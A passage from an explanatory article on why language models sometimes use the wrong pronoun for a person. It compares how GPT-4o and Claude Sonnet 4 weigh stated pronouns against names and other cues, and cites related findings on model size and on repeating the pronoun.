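| Eli, cooking for "the husband" | None quoted | "husband" | "her" |

A model that consistently tracked the stated gender would have avoided the first three errors. Copying the nearest gender cue explains the accountant error, but not the errors with Sophia and Elizabeth, where the nearest cue was the correct pronoun and the model instead followed the gender associated with the name.

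In these cases, models seem to weigh several cues at once. The stated pronoun usually counts most, but a name, a relationship or somebody else's pronoun can outweigh it. The weights differ between models. In the quiz, GPT-4o almost always followed the pronoun, while Claude Sonnet 4 often didn't when a woman's name went with "he". The weights also seem to change with model size. In RUFF, larger models of the same type were generally more accurate, even when the text described two people, but their remaining errors came more often from copying the other person's pronoun and less often from their own defaults.

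A result from Subramonian and colleagues supports this view. Models used the correct pronoun more consistently when it appeared one more time in the text before they began to write. This reminder would add little for a reader who had already connected Elizabeth with "he", but for a model that weighs cues, each further "he" is more evidence against the gender the name suggests.
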